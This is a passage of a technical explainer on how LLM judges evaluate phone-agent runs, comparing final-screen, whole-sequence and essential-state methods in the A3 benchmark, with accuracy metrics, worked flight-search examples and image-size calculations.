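# Judging agent runs from the final screen, the whole sequence or essential states: accuracy, compression and granularity

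## What an LLM judge of agent runs sees and decides

An LLM judge of agent runs is a large language model (LLM) that receives the record of an AI agent's attempt at a computer task and decides whether the attempt succeeded. The agent is a screen-operating agent, a program usually built around a language model that carries out written instructions on a phone, in a browser or on a desktop by tapping, typing and scrolling as a person would. Researchers who measure how often these agents succeed run too many attempts for people to check them all. In some settings, code written for each task can check the attempts, and LLMs now do a growing share of the checking. The designers of a judge choose how much of an attempt to show it and in what form, and these choices can change the verdict.

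### A run and its record

*A3* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Android Agent Arena, a test platform with 201 tasks in 20 widely used phone apps. One short example is to open Gmail and select the "Draft" folder.

An agent attempts the task in a loop. A controller program captures the current screen and sends it to the agent with the instruction. The agent replies with one action, such as a click at certain coordinates, and a translator program turns the reply into a command for the phone. The loop repeats with the new screen until the agent signals completion or reaches a step limit. A run without mistakes might involve four screens and three taps. The agent taps the Gmail icon on the home screen, the menu button in the inbox, and "Drafts" in the list of folders. When the Drafts folder opens, the agent signals that it has finished.

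The record of such an attempt is a trajectory, or simply a run. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, a test of judges on web tasks, write it as a sequence:

T = {o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, (rₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁), oₙ}

Here oᵢ is what the agent observed at step i, rᵢ is the reasoning it wrote down, and aᵢ is the action it took. For the Gmail run, n is 4. On a phone, each observation usually consists of a screenshot, or frame, and a UI tree. The UI tree is structured text (XML on Android) that lists the elements on the screen with attributes such as label, position and whether the element is selected. Android provides the tree for accessibility tools like screen readers, but it is also useful for software that has to determine something the screenshot leaves unclear, such as which of two similar tabs is active.

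A trajectory records only what appeared on the screen, so it can miss a file changed on disk or a setting changed in the background. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Reward Modeling* that even human evaluators struggle to judge such cases from the screenshots.

### Checkers written by hand

Code can sometimes check things that the screenshots don't show. The best example is *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 116 tasks, each with its own setup routine, success check and clean-up routine. If the task is to text a given message to a given number, the check looks for that message to that number in the phone's message database, regardless of how the agent sent it. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared these checkers with human labels and found that they agreed on 94.6% of runs.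 When a checker passed a run, it was right 98.6% of the time, but the checkers missed about one in eight real successes.

To get that reliability, Rawles and colleagues fix the phone model, the Android version and the version of every app. They reset the clock to the same minute in October 2023 before each task, and they use only apps that need no login and can store their data on the device. The apps people use most rarely meet those last two conditions. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 350 tasks in 94 commercial apps for shopping, transport, social media and similar uses. These apps do not expose their databases, server responses or complete UI trees, so a checker like AndroidWorld's has nothing to inspect.

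A3 tries a middle way. Its apps are live third-party products, and its checkers mostly read the UI tree instead of a database. Chai and colleagues distinguish two techniques:

- **Element matching** finds a particular element in the tree and compares its attributes with the correct value. One task asks the agent to open Downloads in Coursera, a course app, and report how much storage is in use. The checker extracts the figure from the tree of the final screen and compares it with the agent's answer. If the tree lacks the text, the checker falls back on optical character recognition, which reads it off the screenshot.
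- **Action matching** checks where the agent clicked. A task in the shopping app Wish asks for a flashlight search, a price filter and then the first item in the results. The checker tests whether the coordinates of the click fall inside the rectangle that the first item occupies.

Either rule can go wrong. If the agent opens the wrong page, backs out and then completes the task properly, a rule about the order of actions may fail a run that any user would accept. A pop-up may also appear after the last step and cover the element the checker looks for. Chai and colleagues mention both problems, and add that their checkers fit specific app versions. Each checker also needs a programmer who can parse the tree and foresee the alternatives. The A3 programmers validated each checker on three correct runs and three wrong ones, which is a small sample of the unexpected situations an agent can meet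 on a phone.

More code does not necessarily help. An audit in *Veritas* (2026) covered the checkers for 82 tasks of a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, about 43,000 lines in all. For 27 of the tasks, the checker accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. (These were not phone tasks.)

Several audits of web and desktop tasks have found that checkers reject successful runs. In an example from Lù and colleagues, a user asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, and the checker failed the answer because it accepted only the bare name. Across five web benchmarks, the official rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts counted as successes. On OSWorld-Verified, a desktop benchmark, Cui and colleagues found no failed run that the scripts had passed, but their two annotators agreed that 34 of the runs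 the scripts had rejected were successful. In one, the agent had switched the Chrome browser to Korean with a typed command instead of through the menus. In another, it had named a photograph "Mount Huashan.jpg", a spelling missing from the list of permitted names.

Some runs are wrongly marked as failures because the task broke, rather than because the checker made a mistake. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that 15.3% of the audited "fail" verdicts on five benchmarks were wrong. Roughly a third of those came from broken tasks, for example because a search engine had gone offline or a CAPTCHA blocked the agent. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) deals with wrong "fail" verdicts by having people review every failed run. They reverse the verdict only where they can show that the agent met the requirements, and they keep the original score beside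 the corrected one.

### A model in place of the rule

An LLM judge doesn't need code written for each task. It receives the instruction and some or all of the trajectory, and it answers "success" or "failure", usually with a reason. It can accept an answer given as a full sentence about Acadia National Park, or a run that takes a detour. The model that runs a judging method is called the method's backbone, and it might be GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, or a competing model. A measured result applies to the combination of method and backbone, since the same method can do well on one model and poorly on another.

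The judge's verdict also depends on how the question is worded. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (Wang, Xue et al., 2026) compared two judging rules on the same set of web runs. Under one, the judge predicted whether the agent had probably completed the task; under the other, it required evidence of completion in the record. The stricter rule could remove most of one agent's reported lead over another, though the ranking stayed the same. Two judges can therefore disagree about a run even when both read the screens correctly.

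Researchers use these verdicts to score agents and to train them. In a benchmark, an agent's score is the share of its runs that the judge accepts. In reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, the verdict is the reward, so accepting a failed run strengthens the behaviour that led to the failure. Neither use is safe unless someone has checked the judge's accuracy, because judges misclassified between 9% and 24% of phone runs across the methods and backbone models that Wang, Gu and colleagues tested.

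### Counting a judge's errors

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels for the same runs. Human labels are the best standard available for most tasks, but they are imperfect. When Lù and colleagues had a second annotator label one agent's runs on a web benchmark, the two annotators' success labels matched in 89.3% of cases.

Take an invented example: 100 runs by a weak agent, of which 10 really succeeded.

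| | Judge: "success" | Judge: "failure" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: success | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Human label: failure | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The judge accepts 6 failed runs (false positives) and rejects 4 successful ones (false negatives). The usual measures are all calculated from these four inner cells. For comparison, the last column below gives the results of a dummy judge that always answers "failure".

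| Measure | What it is | Judge | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | 90/100 = 90% | 90% |
| Precision | share of "success" verdicts that are right | 6/12 = 50% | undefined |
| Recall | share of real successes that the judge recognises | 6/10 = 60% | 0% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 55% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and the share of real failures recognised | (60% + 93.3%)/2 = 76.7% | 50% |
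| Cohen's kappa | agreement beyond what chance would produce | 0.49 | 0 |

Kappa corrects agreement for chance. The judge labels 12% of runs "success" and the human labelers 10%. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, they would agree on "success" in 0.12 × 0.10 = 1.2% of runs and on "failure" in 0.88 × 0.90 = 79.2%, for a total of 80.4% agreement by chance. The observed agreement is 90%, and kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible above chance: (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

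The two columns have the same accuracy. When nearly all runs fail, a program that calls every run a failure without looking at a screen can score 90%, the same as a judge that finds most of the successes. High failure rates are common. In the A3 experiments, the six agents' reported success rates ranged from 2.5% to 21.9%, depending on the agent and the scoring method. If those rates are roughly right, the program would have an accuracy of about 78% to 97%. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) has a similar imbalance in its test of software that detects whether an agent genuinely verified its work. Of 81 human labels, 75 were negative, so a constant "no" would have matched more than 90% of them. The detector's kappa was only 0.29.

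Precision also depends on the share of runs that succeeded, so comparing it across datasets is risky. If the invented judge evaluates 100 new runs, half of which succeeded, and still accepts 60% of successes and 6.7% of failures, its precision rises from 50% to 90% while its accuracy drops from 90% to about 77%. Its recall, balanced accuracy and false-positive rate (the share of failed runs it accepts) stay the same. Real judges can have much higher false-positive rates. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports 45% or more for the judge from WebVoyager, a web-agent project, and 22% or more for WebJudge, another web judge.

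Which errors matter depends on how the judge is used. The invented judge would report a success rate of 12% for an agent whose true rate is 10%. That may be close enough for a leaderboard, since false positives and false negatives largely cancel. The same judge would be a poor training reward, because half of the runs it rewards are failures.

A3 gives the judge model either the last screen, all the screens merged into one image, or short overlapping groups of screens to check against a list of sub-goals. To choose among these methods, a designer needs to know how often each gives the right verdict, on measures that the dummy cannot pass, and what information is lost when many screens are compressed into a single input. The designer also needs to know how detailed a verdict each method can give, because a bare "failure" treats an agent that stopped one tap short the same as one that never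 opened the app.

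## How the three methods work, step by step

The three judging methods in A3 start from the same trajectory and can use the same backbone model. They differ in how many frames the model receives at once, what it is asked about them, and how its replies determine the verdict.

| | Final state | Sequence state | Essential state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | the last one | all of them, merged into one image | a few consecutive ones, merged into one image |
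| UI trees | the last screen's | every screen's, in order | those of the same few screens |
| Question | Is the task complete? | Is the task complete? | Which of the listed states appear here? |
| Reply | yes or no | yes or no | the states found, or "none" |
| Success | the reply is "yes" | the reply is "yes" | every listed state has turned up in some reply |
| Calls to the model | one | one | one per group of screens, plus one if a model writes the list |

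### The last screen

In final-state evaluation, the model receives the task, the last screenshot and a file of the elements on that screen. Marks on the screenshot link the elements to their entries in the file. Chai and colleagues instruct the model to look at attributes such as "selected" and "activated", and at the content description, a short text that app developers attach to an icon for screen readers to announce. The model answers "yes", which counts as success, or "no", and gives a reason that should take account of any element that conflicts with the task.

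This is enough for the Gmail task, since the last screen's tree shows which folder is selected.

Some tasks never produce a screen like that. In one A3 task, the agent has to find the cheapest night next week in a one-bed room at a particular Hong Kong hotel. It must look up several dates and compare the prices, but when it stops, the screen may show only one date and one price. A judge with only that screen can check that the price belongs to the date, but not that the other nights cost more. Chai and colleagues call such tasks multi-frame queries.

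### All the screens in one image

Sequence-state evaluation uses the same yes-or-no question but covers the whole run instead of only the final screen. The evaluator program merges all the screenshots into a single image and supplies the XML files one after another in the same order. The model can then compare hotel prices for different nights, or detect that the agent set a filter and later removed it.

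Chai and colleagues recommend this method for fewer than six states, but many phone tasks have six or more. The appendix to A3 includes prompts for the other two methods but not for this one, which presumably uses wording close to the final-state prompt, with the longer record in place of the last screen.

### Writing the list of essential states

Essential-state evaluation replaces the single question about the task with several smaller ones. Before anyone looks at the run, a person or a model writes down the conditions that must hold at some point if the task is to succeed. The example in A3 is a search on Booking.com for a one-way flight from Beijing to Shanghai on February 20, with two adults. It has seven essential states:

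1. The Booking.com app is open.
2. The flight type is one-way.
3. The departure city is Beijing.
4. The arrival city is Shanghai.
5. The departure date is February 20.
6. The number of adults is two.
7. The search results are on the screen.

Most of these conditions come from the instruction. The last one follows from the word "search", since filling in the form without submitting it would not be a search. None of them refers to a button or a menu, so an agent can set the date before the cities, or go back and fix a mistake, and still meet every condition.

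Chai and colleagues suggest having people write the list of essential states when correctness matters most, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, when the whole evaluation has to run without people. The prompt for GPT-4o includes the flight task and its seven states as an example, along with an instruction to leave out trivial conditions, such as the phone being unlocked or on its home screen. A human check of 30 model-written lists found no errors, but the sample was small and the designers ran the check themselves.

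There is no single correct way to divide a task into states. In the flight example, someone else might combine the two cities into one state, "the route is Beijing to Shanghai", and end up with six states instead of seven. The success verdict would usually stay the same, but any score based on counting states would change. Opening the app counts as one of the seven states, so an agent that only opens Booking.com achieves one of them.

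The same idea helped the A3 team write the tasks. They could make a task harder by adding a state, for example by requiring the agent to sort the results by price or filter out anything over $100.

### Sliding a window along the run

After the list of essential states is made, the evaluator moves a window along the trajectory. At each position, it merges the few screenshots in the window into one image and sends the model this image, the screenshots' UI elements and the list. The model returns either "none" or the states it judges correctly achieved, copied word for word so that a program can match them to the list. If the task asks a question, the model also receives the agent's answer and marks it "yes" or "no" in a separate field.

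In outline, with w for the number of frames in a window and s for the number of frames it moves each time:

```
states = the list of essential states
found  = an empty set

for each window of w consecutive frames, moving s frames at a time:
    image    = the w screenshots merged into one picture
    elements = the UI elements on those screens
    reply    = model(states, image, elements, agent's answer)
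    add the states named in reply to found
    if found contains every state in states:
        return "success"

return "failure"
```

(Stopping as soon as the set is complete saves calls but doesn't affect the verdict.)

The windows overlap when s is smaller than w. Some states are easiest to recognise from a change between two screens, such as a counter going from 1 to 2. Without overlap, those two screens could fall in different windows, and the model would never receive them together.

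A run of n frames, with n at least w, needs ⌈(n − w)/s⌉ + 1 windows, where the brackets mean rounding up. Ten frames with w = 3 and s = 1 need eight windows. Neither the 201-task version of A3 nor Wang and colleagues' description of their re-implementation gives a value for w or s, so anyone repeating the method has to choose both. The choice matters because a window as long as the run produces the same merged image as sequence-state evaluation, with a checklist added, and a one-frame window hides every change from one screen to the next.

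The extra calls use many more tokens, the units of text and image data that a model processes. Wang and colleagues measured this by re-implementing the final-state and essential-state methods, with model-written lists for the essential-state method. With GPT-5-mini, the essential-state judge used an average of 18,800 tokens per run, compared with 2,600 for the final-state judge. With the other four backbones, it used about 8 to 16 times as many tokens as the final-state judge.

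Two features of the procedure affect what it can detect. First, the window prompt in A3, which Chai and colleagues describe as simplified, includes the list but not the original instruction. If the working prompt is the same, the judge cannot detect a requirement that is missing from the list, however clear it is in the instruction. Second, the set of found states only grows, because the reply format lets the model report that a state has been achieved but not that the agent has since undone it.

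### The essential state achieved rate

The same set of found states gives A3 a partial score, the essential state achieved rate or ESAR. If E is the set of listed states for a task and F is the subset that the judge found, then

ESAR = |F| / |E|

where the vertical bars mean "the number of states in". An agent that opens Booking.com, selects a one-way flight and sets both cities before getting stuck has an ESAR of 4/7, or 57%. The ordinary verdict comes from the same fraction: success means that ESAR equals 1, and anything lower is a failure.

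To score an agent on many tasks, a researcher can average the fraction of states achieved in each task or pool the states from all tasks, and the two results can differ widely. Suppose an agent achieves the only state of one task and one of the seven states of another. The average of 1/1 and 1/7 is 57%. Pooling gives two states out of eight, or 25%, because the seven-state task then counts seven times as much as the one-state task.

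*UI-Mem* (2026) trains phone agents by reinforcement learning and uses the same fraction, completed states divided by total states, as a reward. Its designers chose state checks because they had found that a judge given the entire history of screenshots often hallucinated badly.

### One run, three verdicts

An invented run of the flight task shows how the methods can produce different results. The app still has Beijing and Shanghai entered from an earlier search, which shortens the run to ten frames.

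| Frame | What is on the screen | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The phone's home screen | Taps Booking.com |
| 2 | The app's hotel page | Taps "Car rental" by mistake |
| 3 | A car-rental form | Taps "Flights" |
| 4 | A flight form: return trip, Beijing to Shanghai, no date, 1 adult | Taps "One-way" |
| 5 | The same form, now one-way | Taps the date field |
| 6 | A calendar | Taps February 20 |
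| 7 | The form with February 20 and 1 adult | Taps the plus sign beside "Adults" |
| 8 | The form with February 20 and 2 adults | Taps "Search" |
| 9 | A list of flights, with the route and date at the top | Waits for the prices to load |
| 10 | A pop-up offering a discount to new members, covering the flights | Signals that it has finished |

A person would call this a success, because the visit to the car-rental page did no harm and one tap would close the pop-up and show the flights.

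In the **final-state** method, the judge receives frame 10, which shows an advertisement. Depending on how the app draws the pop-up, the UI tree may list only the pop-up's own elements or also the flights underneath. Even if it lists the flights, the results page shows the route and date but not the number of passengers, so the judge can't confirm that the search was for two adults. It will probably answer "no", which is a false negative. Without the pop-up, the judge would still have to guess the number of adults.

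**Sequence state.** The merged image contains everything the judge needs, with the completed form in frame 8 and the flights in frame 9. The right reply is "yes", and the judge will probably give it if it can read a single digit in one of ten shrunken screenshots and doesn't mistake the car-rental page or the pop-up for a sign of failure. The run exceeds the limit Chai and colleagues recommend, whether one counts its ten screens or its seven essential states.

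**Essential state.** With three frames per window and a step of one, the judge collects the states as follows, assuming that it reads every screen correctly:

| Frames in the window | States found for the first time | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | app open | 1 of 7 |
| 2–4 | departure city, arrival city | 3 of 7 |
| 3–5 | one-way | 4 of 7 |
| 4–6 | none | 4 of 7 |
| 5–7 | date | 5 of 7 |
| 6–8 | two adults | 6 of 7 |
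| 7–9 | search results | 7 of 7 |

Every listed state has been matched before the window reaches the pop-up, so the verdict is "success". The car-rental page appears in the first three windows but has no effect, because it neither matches a listed state nor cancels one.

A small change to the run reverses the advantage. Suppose that after frame 8 the agent accidentally taps the minus sign, which takes the number of adults back to one, and then searches. The user asked for two adults, so the run has failed. But "two adults" was already added to the set from the window over frames 6 to 8, and it stays there. When the search results appear, the essential-state judge declares success with a perfect ESAR. A sequence-state judge could catch the error by comparing the two versions of the form. The final-state judge gets the same pop-up as before and again replies "no", which is now correct by luck.

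In a third version, the agent stops at frame 8 and never taps "Search". All three methods should mark this run as a failure, but only the essential-state judge also shows that the agent reached six of the seven states and missed the search results.

| | Run as described (a success) | Adults reset to one (a failure) | Stops before searching (a failure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | no | no | no |
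| Sequence state | yes, if it can read frame 8 | no, if it notices the change | no |
| Essential state | yes, 7 of 7 | **yes, 7 of 7** | no, 6 of 7 |

These are the verdicts to expect from the designs when the model reads the screens well. Real models also misread screens.

### Where the ideas came from

Judging from the final screen is the older practice. In 2024, Pan and colleagues described a judge of this type in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*. A model receives the instruction, the agent's actions and the final screen, then decides whether the agent succeeded. Lù and colleagues later tested this judge, among others, on web runs.

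The essential-states method came out of a problem with early phone benchmarks, many of which stored one correct sequence of actions for each task and compared the agent's actions with it. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *LlamaTouch* why this marks too many successful runs as failures. An agent looking for a rental car, for example, can set three filters in any order, but the stored sequence contains only one order. Opening Microsoft Excel and going to the login page may or may not involve installing the app first. Successful runs of the Excel task still meet the same few conditions along the way, namely that Excel is open and that the login page is showing.

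In LlamaTouch, people annotate these conditions and code checks them. For each of 496 tasks in 57 apps, an annotator first carried out the task in the simplest way while a recorder saved every screen. Software then drew a number over each element, and the annotator picked the elements that mattered and chose a keyword for how to match them. For emptying a Best Buy shopping cart, the annotator marked the message saying that the cart is empty, which must match exactly, and a second piece of text that identifies the cart page. Other keywords accept text with a similar meaning, require an element to be absent, or check whether the phone has a certain app installed.

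To check a new run, the program takes the annotated states in order. For each one, it looks for a screen of the same kind as the annotated screen. It matches screens by the names Android gives them and, where these are too general, by how similar their text is. It then searches the matching screen for the marked element. The task counts as complete only if every state has a match. Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of nearly 80% against human verdicts.

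LlamaTouch says that an earlier web benchmark, WebArena, also checks essential states, in the sense that the final result must contain certain key information. Most LlamaTouch tasks are similar. In 441 of the 496, all the annotated states are on a single screen, usually the last, and only two tasks have states on three different screens. The flight list in A3 therefore goes further than the typical LlamaTouch task, because it covers an agent's progress through a form that changes from screen to screen.

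A3 still requires every state to appear, but their order no longer matters. It describes the states in sentences instead of marking elements, so nobody has to record a reference run, and the descriptions can still apply after an app is redesigned. A model decides whether a screen satisfies each sentence, so the result depends on how well that model reads screens. Wang and colleagues mention two similar systems. AutoEval, from 2025, breaks phone tasks into expected success states, and WebJudge extracts key points from a web task and keeps only the screenshots it rates as relevant.

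A3 has changed several times. An early draft had no essential-state judge. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro read the XML of the final screen for most tasks and a series of XML files for multi-frame queries. When the two models disagreed, a person decided. A later draft, still with 201 tasks, added merged screenshots, the list of essential states and ESAR, and replaced the person with a vote among three models. In both drafts, users could choose between an LLM judge and the hand-written checkers.

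The version published in July 2026 in *Findings of ACL*, a series of conference papers in computational linguistics, has 100 tasks in 20 apps, each app from a different Google Play category. Its title now includes "Essential-State Procedural Evaluation". In it, Chai and colleagues present the method as a remedy for the weaknesses of hand-written checkers on live apps. They call the judge a reward model, a term from reinforcement learning for a model that scores an agent's behaviour. They also added tools for resetting the apps between runs and for recording demonstrations by people and agents.

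Because the task set changed, an agent's success rate or ESAR on the 201 tasks can't be compared directly with its score on the 100. Small score differences on the 201 tasks also need caution, because the results come from single runs, according to the *Responsible NLP Checklist* that accompanies the paper (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Single runs don't show how much an agent's score would vary if it attempted the same tasks again.

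## Errors that follow from the designs themselves

Some errors would occur even if the judge's backbone read every screen correctly, because the input lacks the evidence the judge needs. Others start as small reading errors that the procedure magnifies into wrong verdicts. Both kinds follow from the designs, so one can predict them before testing a judge on real runs. The illustrative calculations below use assumed screen sizes and error rates. They show which mistakes each method is prone to, not how often it makes them.

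### What the last screen leaves out

In one task that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent had to create a subfolder named "Agent_created" in the phone's DCIM folder, where Android stores photos. The agent created the subfolder and then moved to another location before stopping. The run succeeded, but a judge that receives only the last screenshot has no evidence of that.

Missing evidence can also cause a false positive. *ProBench* (Yang, Wang and colleagues) describes two runs of the task "Buy the cheapest wireless mouse". In one, the agent sorts the search results by price and takes the cheapest mouse. In the other, it picks one at random without sorting. Both runs end on a purchase confirmation for a wireless mouse, so a final-state judge will probably pass both. A better backbone would not help, because the judge's input leaves out the steps where the runs differ.

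How common such tasks are depends on who writes them. ProBench, a benchmark for phone agents, classes 68 of its 217 tasks as impossible to judge from the final screen alone, but it includes such tasks deliberately. Only 9 of the 201 tasks in A3 are multi-frame queries, which are questions whose answer draws on several screens. That figure understates the problem because it excludes tasks like the flight search, which would count as an ordinary operation even though its results page doesn't show the number of passengers.

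One remedy is to add a written log of the agent's actions to the last screenshot. Yang and colleagues produce the log either with a program that looks up the element under each click in the UI tree and copies its label, or with a model that compares the screenshots before and after the click and describes what changed. The final-state judge in A3 has no such log.

The last screen reflects anything the agent undid, but only if the agent stops where the result is visible. If the agent creates the subfolder, deletes it by mistake and stops in the DCIM folder, the subfolder is missing from the last screenshot and the judge correctly answers "no". If the agent returns to the home screen instead, the last frame is the same whether or not it deleted the subfolder. Wang and colleagues wrote a rule for their own judge that separates these two cases. Under this rule, later actions do not cancel a success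 "unless they explicitly undo it", so the judge needs the frames in between to apply it.

### How small the screens become

A sequence-state judge has those frames, but merged into a single image, and model providers limit image size. Suppose the evaluator places screenshots of 1080 × 2400 pixels side by side. (Chai and colleagues warn that long sequences make the merged image "flat", which suggests a row.) Six screenshots form an image 6480 pixels wide. If the provider reduces its long edge to 2048 pixels, each screenshot shrinks to about 341 × 759 pixels, 32% of its original width and height. Twenty screenshots form an image 21,600 pixels wide, and each shrinks to about 102 × 228 pixels, less than 1% of its original area.

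A digit 30 pixels tall on the phone would be about 9 pixels tall in the six-screen image, and probably still readable. In the twenty-screen image it would be less than 3 pixels tall, too few to tell a 1 from a 2.

A grid uses more of the permitted image size. Twenty screenshots in seven columns and three rows, with one cell empty, form an image of 7560 × 7200 pixels. Under the same 2048-pixel limit, each screenshot keeps about 293 × 650 pixels, roughly eight times the area it has in a single row. The model then has to follow their order row by row, so the evaluator should number the screenshots.

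The 2048-pixel limit applies only to some models and settings. OpenAI's developer guide, as of October 2026, lists some limits on the length of a side and others on the number of patches, the 32 × 32-pixel squares into which a model divides an image. Anthropic's *Vision*, the corresponding guide for the Claude models, combines a limit on the long edge with one on the number of 28 × 28-pixel patches. The table applies these rules to the same screenshots.

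| Model and setting | Limits | Each of 6 in a row | Each of 20 in a row | Each of 20 in a 7 × 3 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, "high" detail | 2048 px, then 768 px on the short side | 341 × 759 | 102 × 228 | 115 × 256 |
| GPT-5.6, "high" detail | 2048 px and 2,500 patches | 341 × 759 | 102 × 228 | about 230 × 510 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" detail | 2,500 patches | 432 × 960 | about 230 × 510 | about 230 × 510 |
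| GPT-6 Astra, default | 30,000 patches | 1080 × 2400 | about 820 × 1820 | about 800 × 1790 |
| Claude models before 4.7 | 1568 px and 1,568 patches | 261 × 581 | 78 × 174 | 160 × 356 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2576 px and 4,784 patches | 429 × 954 | 129 × 286 | 281 × 625 |

A grid helps most when the limit is on the image's long edge. It makes no difference for GPT-6 Astra at "high" detail, because that limit is on total area. It barely helps on GPT-4o, because a nearly square image is constrained by the 768-pixel limit on the short side. Two rows of ten would be better for GPT-4o, giving each screenshot 173 × 384 pixels.

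Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* includes a short program that calculates an image's exact size after shrinking, so an evaluator can check in advance whether the text will still be readable. Providers reject some merged images because they are too large. Anthropic rejects any image with a side longer than 8,000 pixels, which rules out a row of more than seven of these screenshots. At its default setting, GPT-6 Astra accepts a row of eleven at full size, but OpenAI rejects a row of twelve. The evaluator has to shrink oversized images before sending them, and the table assumes it shrinks them no more than necessary.

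In A3, Chai and colleagues recommend sequence-state evaluation for fewer than six states, and GPT-4o's image limits may also explain that threshold. Their evaluation prompts are for GPT-4o. When three, four or five screenshots are placed in a row, the 768-pixel limit on the short side determines their size, and each screenshot is 346 × 768 pixels. From six onwards, the 2048-pixel limit applies, and every added screenshot makes all the others smaller. Chai and colleagues don't derive the threshold from image limits, so the match could be a coincidence.

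Both providers warn about images of this kind. OpenAI advises enlarging small text and says its models struggle with panoramic images, and twenty phone screens in a row form an image nine times as wide as it is tall. Anthropic warns that Claude may hallucinate when an image is under 200 pixels. A 129-pixel-wide screen inside a larger picture contains no more detail than a separate image of that size, though it is not quite the same case.

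The UI trees are text and do not shrink, so a judge that can't make out the number of adults in the picture may still find it in the tree, provided that the app includes it there and the model finds the right entry among twenty long files. The evaluator can also avoid the shrinkage, which comes from merging the frames, by sending the whole run as separate screenshots. OpenAI accepts up to 1,500 images per request and Anthropic up to 600 for most models.

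Separate images use more tokens. On Claude 4.7 and later, one of these screenshots at full size takes up 3,354 patches, and Anthropic counts each patch as one token. Twenty screenshots use about 67,000 tokens, compared with about 1,000 for the shrunken row.

### Misses multiply and false credits accumulate

An essential-state judge reads only a few frames at a time, so its images shrink less, but its verdict depends on many replies instead of one.

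To pass a successful run, the judge has to find every state on the list. Suppose it recognises each state with probability *r*, and its errors are independent, meaning that a miss on one state makes a miss on another neither more nor less likely. Its chance of finding all *k* states, which is its recall, is then

recall = *r*ᵏ

The flight task has seven states, so a judge that is right about each state 95% of the time (*r* = 95%) accepts 0.95⁷, or about 70%, of successful runs and rejects the other 30%.

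| Chance of recognising each state | 2 states | 4 states | 7 states | 10 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 48% | 35% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 70% | 60% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 90% |

A recall of 90% on seven states requires the judge to recognise each one 98.5% of the time. Overlapping windows make this easier because the judge needs to report a state in only one of the windows that contain it. With a step of one frame, a state visible in a single frame falls within *w* windows (fewer near the ends of the run). If the judge has a 63% chance of recognising the state in each window, three windows raise *r* to 95%, provided the chances are independent.

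The extra windows also give the judge more chances to credit a state that never occurred. Take the flight run in which the agent fills in the whole form but never taps "Search". Six states are real, and the seventh, the search results, is missing. If the judge wrongly reports search results in 2% of windows, the chance that it does so at least once in ten windows is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

One such report is enough, because the evaluator never removes a state from the set. The run passes if the judge also recognises the six real states, and the probability of that is 0.95⁶, or 74%. The overall chance of a false positive is then about 13%.

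The false-credit figure rises from 18% with ten windows to 28% with 16 and 64% with 50. It falls quickly as the number of missed states increases. If the agent missed two states, the judge would have to wrongly credit both, which has only about a 3% chance of happening in ten windows. False positives from this source should therefore come mainly from long runs that missed only one state.

Relaxing the rule would make the judge reject fewer successful runs but accept more failed ones. If six of the seven states were enough, recall on the flight task would rise from 70% to 96%, but the judge would also pass 78% of the runs in which the agent never tapped "Search".

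All these figures hold only if errors are independent, and real errors probably cluster. An app in an unfamiliar language could make the judge miss several states in the same run. Recall on the flight task would be 95% instead of 70% if the misses always came together, because the judge would either find all seven states or miss all seven, and 65% if they never did. The chance of a false credit over ten windows ranges from 2%, if the judge wrongly credits the same runs in every window, to 20%, if it never wrongly credits the same run twice. The figures for independent errors are near the pessimistic end of both ranges.

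A repeat test by Wang and colleagues suggests that many errors recur. They ran their own judge three times on the same 100 runs, and the verdict changed on only 6 runs with GPT-5-mini as the backbone and 4 with Gemini 3 Flash. On the full dataset, this judge got about 9% of verdicts wrong. If it made those errors at random each time, about 25 of the 100 verdicts would have changed. The test used identical inputs and a different judging method, so it is only indirect evidence about overlapping windows. But those windows share most of their frames, and a model that misreads a digit in one may well misread it in the next. Overlap would then recover fewer misses and add fewer false credits than the formula predicts.

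The measured results only partly fit the idea that misses multiply when a judge has to confirm every state on a list. With GPT-5-mini, the essential-state judge had a precision of 92% and a recall of 64%, but the final-state judge, which has no list to complete, had a recall of just 62%.

The list of essential states can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues object that essential-state evaluation can be no more accurate than a model's division of the task into states. Omitting a necessary condition leads to false positives, and including an unnecessary one to false negatives. If the list for the Gmail task included "the menu is open", the evaluation would wrongly fail an agent that reached the Drafts folder by another route.

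### What a window cannot check

Three further errors would remain if the judge had a perfect list and recognised every state correctly.

The essential-state judge keeps a state in its set even if the agent later undoes it, as in the flight run where the number of adults went back to one. In the subfolder task, it therefore passes the run whether the agent navigates out of the new folder or deletes it. The final-state judge rejects both versions if they end on the home screen, so each judge gets one of the two right. Letting the model report that a state no longer holds could fix this, but the model could then cancel a real success by misreading a screen.

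**Essential states are checked without regard to order.** One hard task in A3 asks the agent to sort nearby barbecue restaurants by distance in Google Maps, select the first one and start navigation. The essential states might be "results are sorted by distance", "the first restaurant is selected" and "navigation has started". Suppose the agent selects the first restaurant in the unsorted list, starts navigation, goes back, sorts the list and stops. All three states occurred, but the navigation was to the wrong restaurant. A more precise state, such as "navigation to the nearest restaurant has started", would solve this only if the same window also showed which restaurant is nearest.

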